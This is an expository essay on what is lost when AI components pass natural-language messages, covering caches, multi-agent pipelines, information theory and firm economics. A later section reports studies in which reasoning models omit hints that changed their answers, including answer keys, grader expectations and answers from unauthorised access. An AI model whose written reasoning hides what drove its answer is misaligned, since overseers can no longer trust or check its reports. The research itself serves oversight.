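# Natural language as the interface between AI components, and what it loses

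## Components, messages and the idea of codified knowledge

Many AI systems consist of several components that send one another written text. A component is any part of a system that takes an input and returns an output, such as a language model, a search program or a speech recogniser. In a common arrangement, one language model drafts a plan and another carries it out. Natural language suits these messages because models from different companies can exchange it without adaptation, and an engineer can read it to find out what went wrong.

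Passing only words between components may also lose information. A language model performs billions of calculations for every word it writes, but the next component receives only the words. If those calculations held useful information that the words lack, a single model doing the whole job would have kept it. Researchers disagree about how much a divided system loses this way and whether the benefits of dividing the work outweigh the loss.

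### From text to internal states and back

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is often a whole word. In other languages, it tends to be smaller. For example, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to their input, so each vector gathers information about the token's context from layer to layer. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in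 its vocabulary.

Jurafsky and Martin use the example "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Someone who sees only the text "So long and thanks for all" can't tell that "the" was a close second to "all".

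A model's internal state consists of the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. Much of the research on communication between models involves one part of that state, the key-value (KV) cache. For every token, each layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more that token's value contributes to the current position. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the program stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them at each step.

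*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides the process into two phases. In prefilling, the model processes the whole input at once and fills the cache. In decoding, it writes one token at a time, reading the cache at each step and adding an entry for the new token. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on shrinking the cache, explains that its size grows with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of layers. A model with 40 layers that has read 1,000 tokens therefore holds 40,000 sets of keys and values, most of them intermediate results from layers before the last.

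The cache depends only on the model and the text, so a second copy of the same model, given the same full text, would build the same cache, apart from rounding. A different model or a shorter text would produce a different cache. A model's context is the text it can attend to at a given moment, and messages between components are nearly always much shorter than the sender's context.

### Agents, pipelines and compound systems

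An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions and context. It can write messages and often use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. In a single-agent system, one agent does the whole task in one context, while in a multi-agent system, several agents work on the task and exchange messages, usually in different roles. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026), a software-engineering study, gives generation, refinement and validation as typical roles.

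A pipeline is simpler because its components run in a set order, each taking the previous one's output as its input. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) describes one built to answer questions that require several facts in succession. A planner splits the question into ordered steps, a series of workers carries them out and passes messages forward, and an aggregator writes the answer. Tran and Kiela compared this pipeline with a single model that reasons through the same question in one go.

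The broadest term is compound AI system. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a system that handles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". A retriever is a search program that finds documents for a model to read. The definition covers both a chatbot with a web browser and AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic program that checks deductions in geometry. Either ordinary code or a language model can decide which component runs next. Compound systems were already common in early 2024, when staff at the software company Databricks found retrieval in 60% of applications built on language models and chains of several steps in 30%.

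Zaharia and colleagues give practical reasons for building this way. Suppose a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems and tripling its training budget would raise the figure to 35%. Drawing many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. A retriever can supply facts newer than the model's training data, and it can limit the model to files that a user has permission to see. They also say that such a system is harder to train than a single model, which developers can train from end to end because a training signal can travel back through every layer. The signal stops at a search engine or a code interpreter, so developers need other methods to adapt the parts to each other. In their example, the model that writes search queries would ideally learn which queries suit its retriever.

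The rest of this discussion uses one example. A customer writes to a hardware supplier about 120 faulty hinges. One agent, the planner, reads the letter, the order history and the supplier's refund rules, then writes an instruction to a second agent, the solver, to work out the refund for 120 hinges at the March price. The solver can open the price lists but has not seen the letter. There are two March lists, an original at £4.00 a hinge and a revised one at £4.50. The letter mentions a delivery date after the revision, and the planner's internal state, if someone could inspect it, would point to the revised list. None of this is in the message. The solver opens the original list and returns £480, but the correct refund is £540.

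A boundary is a place where one component's work reaches another only through a message. Without the boundary, one agent would have had the letter, the rules and both price lists in the same context when it did the multiplication. A longer message could also have prevented the mistake, but the planner would have had to identify the two lists as a likely source of confusion and write the extra text, and the solver would have had to read it.

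### Codification in the theory of the firm

Companies have the same trouble passing knowledge between employees. An engineer can put some of what she knows into a manual, but her successor has to learn the rest by working beside her. Codification means putting what one knows or has computed into symbols that someone else can use. It takes effort from the writer, and it succeeds only if the reader has the background to understand the result.

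Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, argued that firms exist because they share and transfer knowledge better than markets do. The prevailing view was that firms exist to hold down transaction costs, which arise when self-interested people deal with one another. The knowledge that firms share includes information, such as the fact that the warehouse holds 100 items, and know-how, such as the rule of reordering when 25 remain. People who work together for a long time develop a common understanding, which lets them transfer knowledge more easily than strangers can.

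Kogut and Zander tested part of the theory in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (1993, reprinted 2003). They used a questionnaire to gather data on 35 major Swedish innovations and on 82 occasions when a company had transferred the ability to manufacture one of them to another country. They scored how easy the manufacturing process was to write down, how easy it was to teach and how complex it was. The harder the technology was to codify or teach, the more likely the company was to transfer it to a subsidiary it owned instead of licensing it to another firm. The data cover companies' choices, so they are only indirect evidence of what is lost at a firm's border. The economist David Teece, whom Kogut and Zander cite, provides more direct evidence on cost. In his 1977 study of 27 projects, transferring the technology accounted for between 2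 and 59% of total project costs, and the cost fell with each repeated transfer.

Other economists have disputed the larger theory. *Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm* objects that a theory of organisational knowledge cannot by itself explain much about why firms exist. That objection does not refute the narrower finding that hard-to-codify knowledge tends to stay on one side of a border, which is the finding that has a parallel in AI.

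Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, looked at the codes themselves, meaning the technical languages that groups develop for their own use. The model in their 2006 draft has a salesman who meets clients and an engineer who solves their problems. The two can learn only a limited number of words, so each word has to cover a class of problems. When the engineer hears word $k$, the $n_k$ problems that the word covers are all still possible, and finding the right one costs $d(n_k)$, which rises with $n_k$. If the salesman uses word $k$ with frequency $p_k$, the expected cost of the code is

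$$D = \sum_k p_k \, d(n_k).$$

If one of three possible problems makes up 60% of cases and the others 20% each, and the pair can learn two words, the best code is the one that leaves the engineer the fewest problems to consider on average. It gives the common problem its own word and uses the other word for both rare ones, so the engineer considers an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 problems. If the common problem shared a word with a rare one, the average would be 1.8. In general, an efficient code has precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones. A code that suits one department therefore works badly for another whose frequent events are different. A firm that wants its departments to work together must either accept a more generic common language or employ a manager who translates.

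Mismatched codes can contribute to fatal mistakes as well as slow people down. Crémer and colleagues recount how, on 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone on board. One of the causes was that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and Army pilots did not.

The parallel with AI is limited because a language model, unlike the salesman, has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and can write at length. It is constrained instead by how long the message may be and by which parts of the computation reach the message at all. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) nevertheless applies the economics of the firm to agents, treating the work of keeping them synchronised and repeatedly sending them the same context as a transaction cost inside an organisation. Kogut and Zander's account may fit better, since it does not require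 the parties to have conflicting interests, and the components of one developer's system usually have none.

The question matters for proposals to build advanced AI out of many specialised parts. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general capability should come from many task-focused services instead of one all-purpose agent, partly because developers can control and monitor what passes between components. He expected little benefit from merging distinct tasks and held that the services model loses neither efficiency nor generality. If knowledge is hard to codify for transfer between AI components, the boundaries that make such a system easier to control would also make it less capable.

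### The argument in five steps

The case that text boundaries carry a real cost needs all five of the following claims.

1. A model's internal state holds task-relevant information that its text omits. In the refund example this is whatever in the planner's computation favours the revised price list. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of methods that send internal states between models in place of text, names uncertainty and alternative hypotheses among the things that a message of limited length may leave out.

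2. A receiver would do better with that information. This does not follow from the first claim, because a solver that would have opened the revised list anyway gains nothing from a hint.

3. One model doing the whole task avoids the loss. Tran and Kiela give this claim a formal version. The sender produces its message from its context, so the message cannot contain more information about the right answer than the context does. Their result assumes that the single model makes full use of what its context holds.

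4. At equal compute, nothing gained by dividing the work makes up for the loss. Equal compute means that both systems get the same stated budget. Tran and Kiela count thinking tokens, the tokens that a model spends on intermediate reasoning, and leave out the prompt and the final answer. The possible gains from division include shorter contexts and independent checks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the dispute over whether multi-agent systems are worth building as a live one, with formal arguments on both sides.

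5. The experiments that show this divide capabilities, and not merely work. Two copies of one model that each take half of a job divide the work, and either could have done the other's half. A system divides capabilities when its components can do different things, as when a model trained on chemistry depends on a translation model that knows no chemistry. Drexler's services are specialists, so a result from copies of a single model applies to them only if unlike components lose information in the same way.

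## What a message can lose

A solver can return the wrong refund because the planner left something out, couldn't put something into words, or wrote something the solver misread, and each of these faults needs a different fix.

### Selection, expression and interpretation

Selection loss is information that the sender knew or worked out but omitted from its message. The planner in the refund example read the delivery date in the customer's letter and could have repeated it if asked. But it wrote "the March price", so the solver had to guess which of the two lists to use.

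Expression loss is information in the sender's internal state that its words do not convey. Suppose the planner's computation favoured the revised list, but when asked which list applied, the planner replied only that it was the March one. An engineer who inspected the planner's internal numbers might find the preference. The solver has only the words, and asking the planner for a longer message would not help.

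Interpretation loss is information that a message conveys but the receiver fails to recover. If the planner had written "use the list revised in March" and the solver had opened the first file with "March" in its name, the refund would still have been wrong, even though the message was complete.

An engineer can distinguish selection loss from expression loss by asking the sender a follow-up question. If the sender can supply the missing fact, it could have included it in the original message, so the loss was one of selection. But a model that reasons for longer may manage to state a preference it could not state at first, and leaving that preference out from then on is selection loss. To detect interpretation loss, an engineer can give the same message to a stronger reader, or give the same reader more time. If either recovers the missing meaning, the message contained enough information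 and the original reading missed it.

The closest published scheme is in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), which studies agents that each hold part of the evidence for a decision. The scheme has three requirements. Sufficiency means the message's form can carry what the decision needs, selection means the agents send the relevant evidence, and utilization means the receiver uses it correctly. Failures of selection and utilization correspond to selection loss and interpretation loss. Expression loss has no counterpart in the scheme, because in the experiments a program copied the evidence, which was short written facts, into the messages unchanged.

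One of their tasks produced nearly the simplest form of selection loss. An agent had an error code in its context and had to send it to a second agent, which held the manual and would reply with the matching entry. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, left the code out in 32 of 50 exchanges.

### When the text loses nothing

Expression loss disappears when the receiver has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the sender and gets everything the sender read and wrote. Although a model computes far more than it writes, the receiver then rebuilds the same KV cache.

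A single model reaches its own earlier work through that cache too. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), a paper on connecting models through their caches, describes each new token as a prediction from the latest token and the cache of everything before it. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens so far, in the prompt and in the model's own writing, $K$ is the cache that a text produces and $F$ is the model's prediction, then

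$$t_{n+1} = F\big(t_n, K(t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})\big).$$

The model's computation on earlier tokens affects the next token only through the cache. The program's choice of each token involves chance, but the text includes every token chosen.

A copy of the model can therefore recover things that a human reader can't. Given "So long and thanks for", it would recompute that "the" was a close second to "all" as the next word.

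Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, tested how closely a model's continuation from a saved cache matches its continuation after reading the document from scratch. Zhang computed the cache for a document with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then saved and reloaded it. When the program always took the most probable token, all 24 tokens of the two continuations agreed. The scores behind the next-token prediction differed by at most 0.02, which Zhang attributes to hardware rounding. When Zhang stored the cache at half the numerical precision, only 16 of 32 tokens agreed with the original, although the text stayed fluent and on topic.

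In that test, the model read a document it had not written. Liu describes RelayCaching, a method for text that one agent writes and another reads. It passes the sender's cache to a receiver running the same model. The cache the sender built while writing closely matches the one the receiver would have built by reading, so RelayCaching reuses more than 80% of it and recomputes the few places where the two differ.

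An exact cache match requires identical text from the first token onwards. Most multi-agent systems don't meet that condition because each agent usually starts with its own instructions, which change the cache of everything after them. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for reusing caches, describes two reasons the same passage can yield different caches. Models with different weights compute different keys and values, even if they share an architecture and a tokenizer. Different preceding text also changes the cache, so a cache moved to a new context lacks the influence of the new text and has the wrong positions. *KVCOMM* (2025) treats the effect of preceding text as an offset and estimates it from earlier, similar requests. *Agent Primitives* (2026) assumes that reading a cache is equivalent to reading the tokens behind it when both agents share weights and a positional encoding, and its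 experiments use only agents that run the same model.

A different cache doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost. A solver with its own instructions and the planner's full transcript computes different numbers from the planner's, but has every word the planner had. It may interpret those words differently, which would be an interpretation loss.

Rebuilding a cache takes computation. In Zhang's measurements on a laptop, reading 3,774 tokens from scratch took 14.7 seconds, while one further step with the cache already in memory took 0.3 seconds. A divided system can avoid the loss by passing full transcripts around, but it then has to process the same text several times. A comparison at equal compute includes this repeated reading if it counts all tokens, but not if it counts only thinking tokens.

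### Whether a single agent's reasoning is latent

Tran and Kiela say that, of their two main designs, the single agent keeps its intermediate reasoning "latent within a single chain", while the pipeline turns it into explicit messages. If "latent" means that the single agent carries its reasoning forward in a form that text cannot capture, the lossless case contradicts them.

Tran and Kiela's single agent also reasons in text. It writes thinking tokens, and each later token depends on the earlier ones through a cache that those tokens and the prompt determine. When Tran and Kiela analysed errors, they searched this thinking text for the correct answer. The calculations inside the model's layers as it produces a single token do stay out of the text, but every worker in the pipeline does such calculations too.

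"Latent" is accurate in a weaker sense. The single agent doesn't have to prepare its reasoning for another reader, and its later steps can attend to intermediate results from every layer without recomputing them. But a fresh copy of the model could recompute the same results from the prompt and the thinking text.

The two designs differ in how much text the later steps can see. When a single agent reaches its fourth step, its context holds the question, everything it has read and all its earlier reasoning, including the options it rejected. A worker that depends on a message for the earlier steps sees only what the previous worker passed on. If the workers are copies of one model, the loss at a boundary begins when the sender leaves text out. If the receiver is a different model, it can't rebuild the sender's state even from the full text, so expression loss is possible without any shortening.

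### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument compares a reader of the full context with a reader of a message made from that context. It holds whether or not the reasoning is stored in latent form.

Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ the full context and $M = g(C)$ the message. The function $g$ may involve chance, since a model draws its words at random. The message has no connection with the answer except through the context. Mutual information, $I(Y;C)$, is the average number of bits by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

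$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

To see why, count what $C$ and $M$ together reveal about $Y$ in two orders. Starting with the context gives $I(Y;C) + I(Y;M \mid C)$, where the second term is what the message adds for someone who already has the context. Starting with the message gives $I(Y;M) + I(Y;C \mid M)$. The totals must be equal, and the message adds nothing to the context it came from, so $I(Y;M \mid C) = 0$. This leaves

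$$I(Y;C) - I(Y;M) = I(Y;C \mid M) \ge 0.$$

The gap is the information about the answer that remains in the context after someone has read the message.

Bits are not the same as right answers, so Tran and Kiela add a proof about errors. They define $P_e(X)$ as the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach if it saw only $X$. Take any rule for answering from the message, and let $r(a \mid m)$ be the probability that it gives answer $a$ after reading message $m$. Someone who has the full context $c$ can arrange to give answer $a$ with probability

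$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(a \mid g(c)) \,\big],$$

where the average runs over the messages that the sender might write in that context. In words, the reader of the context first writes the message that the sender would have written, then answers from that message alone. This imitation makes exactly as many errors as the original. Since the best rule that uses the context can't be worse than the imitation, $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$.

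In the refund example, $C$ contains the letter, the order history, the refund rules and both price lists. A single agent with all of this could write the planner's instruction, then use only that instruction and the price lists to return £480, as the solver did. It could also use the delivery date and return £540.

The argument requires $C$ to include everything that any part of the divided system can access. If the solver could query a stock database that the single agent could not, its answer would no longer depend on $C$ alone, and the inequality would not rank the two designs.

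### The cost of a message

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, proved a related result for whole networks of agents. In their model, agents pass messages through a network without loops, some agents receive outside signals such as search results, and the last agent acts. They compare the network with a central decision maker that sees all the outside signals and makes the best possible use of them. For every bounded measure of loss, the network's expected loss is at least as high as the central decision maker's. This is because the final action depends on the truth only through the outside signals, so discussion among the agents can't add information about the truth.

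A new signal, such as the results of running a program's tests, can lower the best achievable loss, but a critic that only rereads the final message can't. In an extreme case, Ao and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice questions about 200 entities they had invented. The model answered 24.3% correctly from memory and 82.7% with a lookup tool.

They also derived a formula for the cost of communication. Let $H$ be whatever information the sender has, and score a forecast by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true answer. If $V$ is the lowest expected log loss that a forecaster can reach from given information, then

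$$V(M) - V(H) = I(Y;H \mid M).$$

This is the gap from the data processing inequality, with $H$ in place of $C$. The formula also applies to a chain of messages, where the losses from each handoff add up. A handoff that preserves everything relevant to the answer adds no loss, so a long chain need not be worse than a short one. These results are in the paper's first version, from March 2026. The November revision mainly concerns how agents should report when a coordinator can go back to the source records.

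To see what the formula measures, suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, equally likely at the start. When a sender studies the question and says "A", it is 95% sure half the time and 60% sure the other half. Its confidence is accurate, so it is right in 95% of the first group of cases and 60% of the second. A receiver that hears only "A" should give A a probability of (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775.

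The uncertainty left in a two-way question, when one answer has probability $p$, is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}.$$

The receiver's uncertainty is $h(0.775) = 0.769$ bits. If the receiver also knew the sender's confidence, that uncertainty would be $h(0.95) = 0.286$ bits half the time and $h(0.60) = 0.971$ bits the other half, an average of 0.629 bits. Leaving out the confidence therefore loses 0.769 − 0.629 = 0.14 bits of information.

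If the receiver knows nothing else, those bits don't change its accuracy, because it answers A at either level of confidence and is right 77.5% of the time overall. Log loss changes with any shift in the probabilities, but accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable.

Suppose the receiver also has its own signal, which is right 70% of the time regardless of the correct answer or the sender's confidence. If it receives only "A" from the sender, the odds in favour of A are 0.775 to 0.225, or about 3.4 to 1. A signal for B multiplies those odds by 3/7, which lowers them to about 1.5 to 1. A is still more likely, so the receiver's own signal never changes its answer, and its accuracy stays at 77.5%.

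If the receiver knows how confident the sender is, it can tell when to follow its own signal, which is right 70% of the time. Suppose the sender says A and the receiver's signal points to B. If the sender is 95% sure, the odds still favour A by about 8 to 1, so the receiver follows the sender. If the sender is only 60% sure, the signal lowers the odds of A from 1.5 to 1 to 0.64 to 1, so the receiver does better to choose B. Averaged over the two cases, the receiver's accuracy is (0.95 + 0.70) / 2 = 82.5%.

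| What the receiver has besides the message | Accuracy if the message is "A" | Accuracy if the message includes the confidence | Information lost by leaving out the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0.14 bits |
| Its own signal, right 70% of the time | 77.5% | 82.5% | 0.13 bits |

Slightly less information is lost in the second row, because the receiver's own signal makes up for a little of it, yet the loss in accuracy rises from zero to five percentage points. The number of bits lost therefore doesn't show how many more answers a system would get right, which depends on what else the receiver knows and which decision it has to make.

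Adding "60% sure" to the message removes the whole loss. This was a selection loss, because the sender could have reported its confidence accurately but left it out. The same five points would be an expression loss if the sender could not report its confidence accurately, or an interpretation loss if the message included "60% sure" and the receiver treated it as certainty.

A stated probability is enough here because the receiver's signal and the sender's evidence are independent once the answer is fixed. Chu and Shen give the general rule for that situation. If $n$ agents report probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and share some public information $S$, the correct joint probability follows from

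$$\operatorname{logit} P = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{logit} P_i - (n-1)\operatorname{logit} \Pr(Y=1 \mid S),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. The subtraction is there because every agent's report already includes the public information. In a test with three agents, each reading a separate sensor on the same machine, two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 reported their probabilities exactly, and the rule recovered the correct joint probability for all 32 patterns of readings.

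When pieces of evidence matter only in combination, exchanging probabilities can lose all the relevant information. In Chu and Shen's example, one agent's data shows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another's shows which one the warehouse delivered. Each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever connector its data shows. Exchanging these estimates therefore loses the full bit of information that exchanging the connector types would provide. In a harder version that added capacities and temperature ratings, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the specifications gave it in all 60. The agents could have written the connector types, but the required format allowed only a number.

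### What the theorems leave out

The theorems show which design has the higher maximum performance, but the size of the difference has to be measured. The difference is zero if the message keeps everything relevant to the answer, and it can be as large as the whole value of the context.

Ao and colleagues did measure it in one setting, using 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly when it saw the question itself. In a relay of three agents, where each later agent saw only the previous agent's prose, the last agent answered 43.5% correctly. Much of this fall comes from the set-up. The first agent had instructions to analyse the question without answering it. The later agents never saw the question, and they saw the answer choices only if the first agent happened to repeat them.

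Ao and colleagues also compared the prose relay with one that passed on a probability for each of the four choices. On 50 questions, the probability relay reached 75.2% and the prose relay 58.1%. They take this as evidence that the form of the message matters. It is weak evidence about prose itself, because the first agent in the probability relay had to estimate the answer, while the first agent in the prose relay was told not to give one. A fairer test would let the prose agent write "probably B, possibly D".

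Both theorems are also limited by their assumption that the agent uses its context perfectly. As *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* points out, they hold for an agent whose accuracy doesn't fall as its context fills up, and Ao and colleagues' central decision maker has unlimited capacity. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this. If a model in practice uses only a degraded version of $C$, the inequality no longer guarantees that it does better than a reader of a good message, because the message may preserve something the degraded version has lost.

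The theorems also ignore how much computation the agents use. Tran and Kiela frame their argument as one about equal thinking budgets, but the proof sets no budget and covers all possible predictors, including ones that no computer could run. A version with a budget would need one agent to play the planner and then the solver for the same number of tokens, and to ignore the planner's material while playing the solver. One agent might come close to that if the planner and solver are copies of the same model, but a general model can't be expected to imitate a specialist that knows things it doesn't.

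Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that does take the reader's abilities into account. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use. The usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $X$ improves the best forecast within that set:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

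The first term is the lowest expected log loss without $X$ (the empty-set sign marks its absence), and the second is the lowest with $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the data processing inequality can fail.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. In principle, the encrypted text holds as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decode it. A reader that can't break the code gets almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes much more of it usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives an example without encryption, in which a reader restricted to linear functions may extract little from a representation that encodes the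 answer in a strongly nonlinear way.

A message from one agent to another can, like decryption, make information easier to use without adding any. Suppose the planner spends 2,000 tokens comparing the delivery date with the dates of the price lists and then writes "use the revised list". The message contains nothing that couldn't be derived from the letter and the lists, but it spares the solver the comparison, which a solver with a small token budget might have got wrong.

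This doesn't by itself favour dividing the work, because a single agent could write the same sentence in its own reasoning and then use it. A divided system gains only if the solver works better without the other material in its context, or if the planner can make a comparison that the single agent can't. Whether dividing the work helps is still an open question when we consider usable information, although the data processing inequality seemed to settle it.

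Chu and Shen's manual task shows how much the reader's computation can matter when the information stays the same. In the largest version, a program compressed the manual's 1,024 yes-or-no decisions into a hexadecimal string that fitted within 256 tokens. Given the complete string, the error code and up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, the final reader, Qwen3.5-27B, found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. When the second agent learned the code first and sent only the matching entry, the reader was right in all 25, with messages limited to 64 tokens. The reader was also right every time when it received the full string again with the same prompts and up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning. The three earlier errors were therefore interpretation losses, which the reader overcame by reasoning for longer.

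## How much of a model's computation reaches its text

The argument's first claim is that a model's internal state holds task-relevant information that its text omits. Researchers can test this on one model at a time by comparing what it computed with what it wrote.

### Bits in a token and bits in an activation

The usual argument that the loss is large rests on counting bits. Each token a model chooses from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17.2$ bits. An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. If it consists of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, it takes up 65,536 bits, about 3,800 times as many. Liu makes a similar comparison to describe the limits of text messages.

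This ratio compares storage space, which is a poor measure of information. The model computes its activations from the prompt by a fixed rule, so with ten-token prompts, an activation can't take more distinct values than there are prompts of that length. Since 172 bits are enough to identify the prompt, the other 65,000 or so bits of storage are redundant.

With a prompt of several thousand tokens that limit no longer helps, but much of the storage may still be noise or repetition. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a paper on replacing the text output of tools with vectors, gives a formula that allows for this. The capacity of $m$ vectors is

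$$C = m \, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B,$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of effective coordinates in each vector and $B$ is the number of values that a reader could tell apart in each coordinate. Suppose that only 100 of the 4,096 coordinates were effective, with 16 distinguishable values each. The vector would then hold 400 bits, which is what 23 tokens can hold. Those figures are invented, and the formula is itself a ceiling, since it assumes that every combination of values can occur.

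*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information activations hold, rather than how much they could hold. In an experiment on 262,144 passages of text and a small open model, Llama 3.2-1B, a separate network learned to compress the activations at each layer into binary codes. The estimated information in an activation rose with the number of tokens before it, then levelled off. Deeper layers held more and levelled off later. An activation therefore doesn't keep accumulating everything in a growing context. However, the estimate counts all the variety in the activations, including grammar and other things irrelevant to a given task.

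Tokens can also carry much less information than their maximum. When a model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and then writes it, someone who knew the probabilities learns only 0.38 bits. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) considers memories of 110 to 281 bits, which would in principle fit into 7 to 17 tokens. The language model using the memory needed far more tokens. The most compact version it could decode reliably took about 20 tokens of ordinary language per component of the memory, and a code that took about half as many caused more errors.

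These counts don't show whether the missing bits matter. In the refund example, the planner's message left out which of two price lists to use, a single bit of information.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what moved the answer

A more direct test is to introduce something that influences the model's answer and see whether its reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space.

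Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted the hint as the cause if the answer switched to that option, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs. Some of those answers may have switched for other reasons, in which case the model had no influence from the hint to disclose.

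One hint cited a Stanford professor who favoured the wrong option. Another told the model it had chosen that option in an earlier conversation. The rest included an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, a note on what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. Young measured disclosure in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and separately, a program searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

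| Hint | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement | Disclosed, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the first measure, models disclosed 69.7% of influential hints overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. Because the results depend so much on the wording and the judge, we can't use the rates to estimate what share of a model's reasoning goes unwritten,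 but they show that the written reasoning often omits a cause strong enough to change the answer.

The causes missing from a model's text may be useful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The result in Young's paper most relevant to a divided system is a side comparison. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers. The gap was widest in models such as GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, where the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them only to select one option, and a short reply leaves out nearly everything. Either way, if an agent passes on only its final answer, most of what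 is lost here is information it had already put into words, which makes this a case of selection loss.

### Reasoning that never reaches the text

The hint studies group two faults together. A model can use a fact without mentioning it, which leaves the next component uninformed, or it can give a wrong account of where its answer came from, which misleads the next component.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a simple case of the first. A version of Claude completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". To answer, it had to identify the animal, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered "6", so the unwritten step had helped to produce the answer.

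They found the pattern with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which works out which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defines it for each layer $\ell$ as an average over token positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

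Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, then converting the result into word scores the way the model converts its last layer's activations, gives a ranked list of words.

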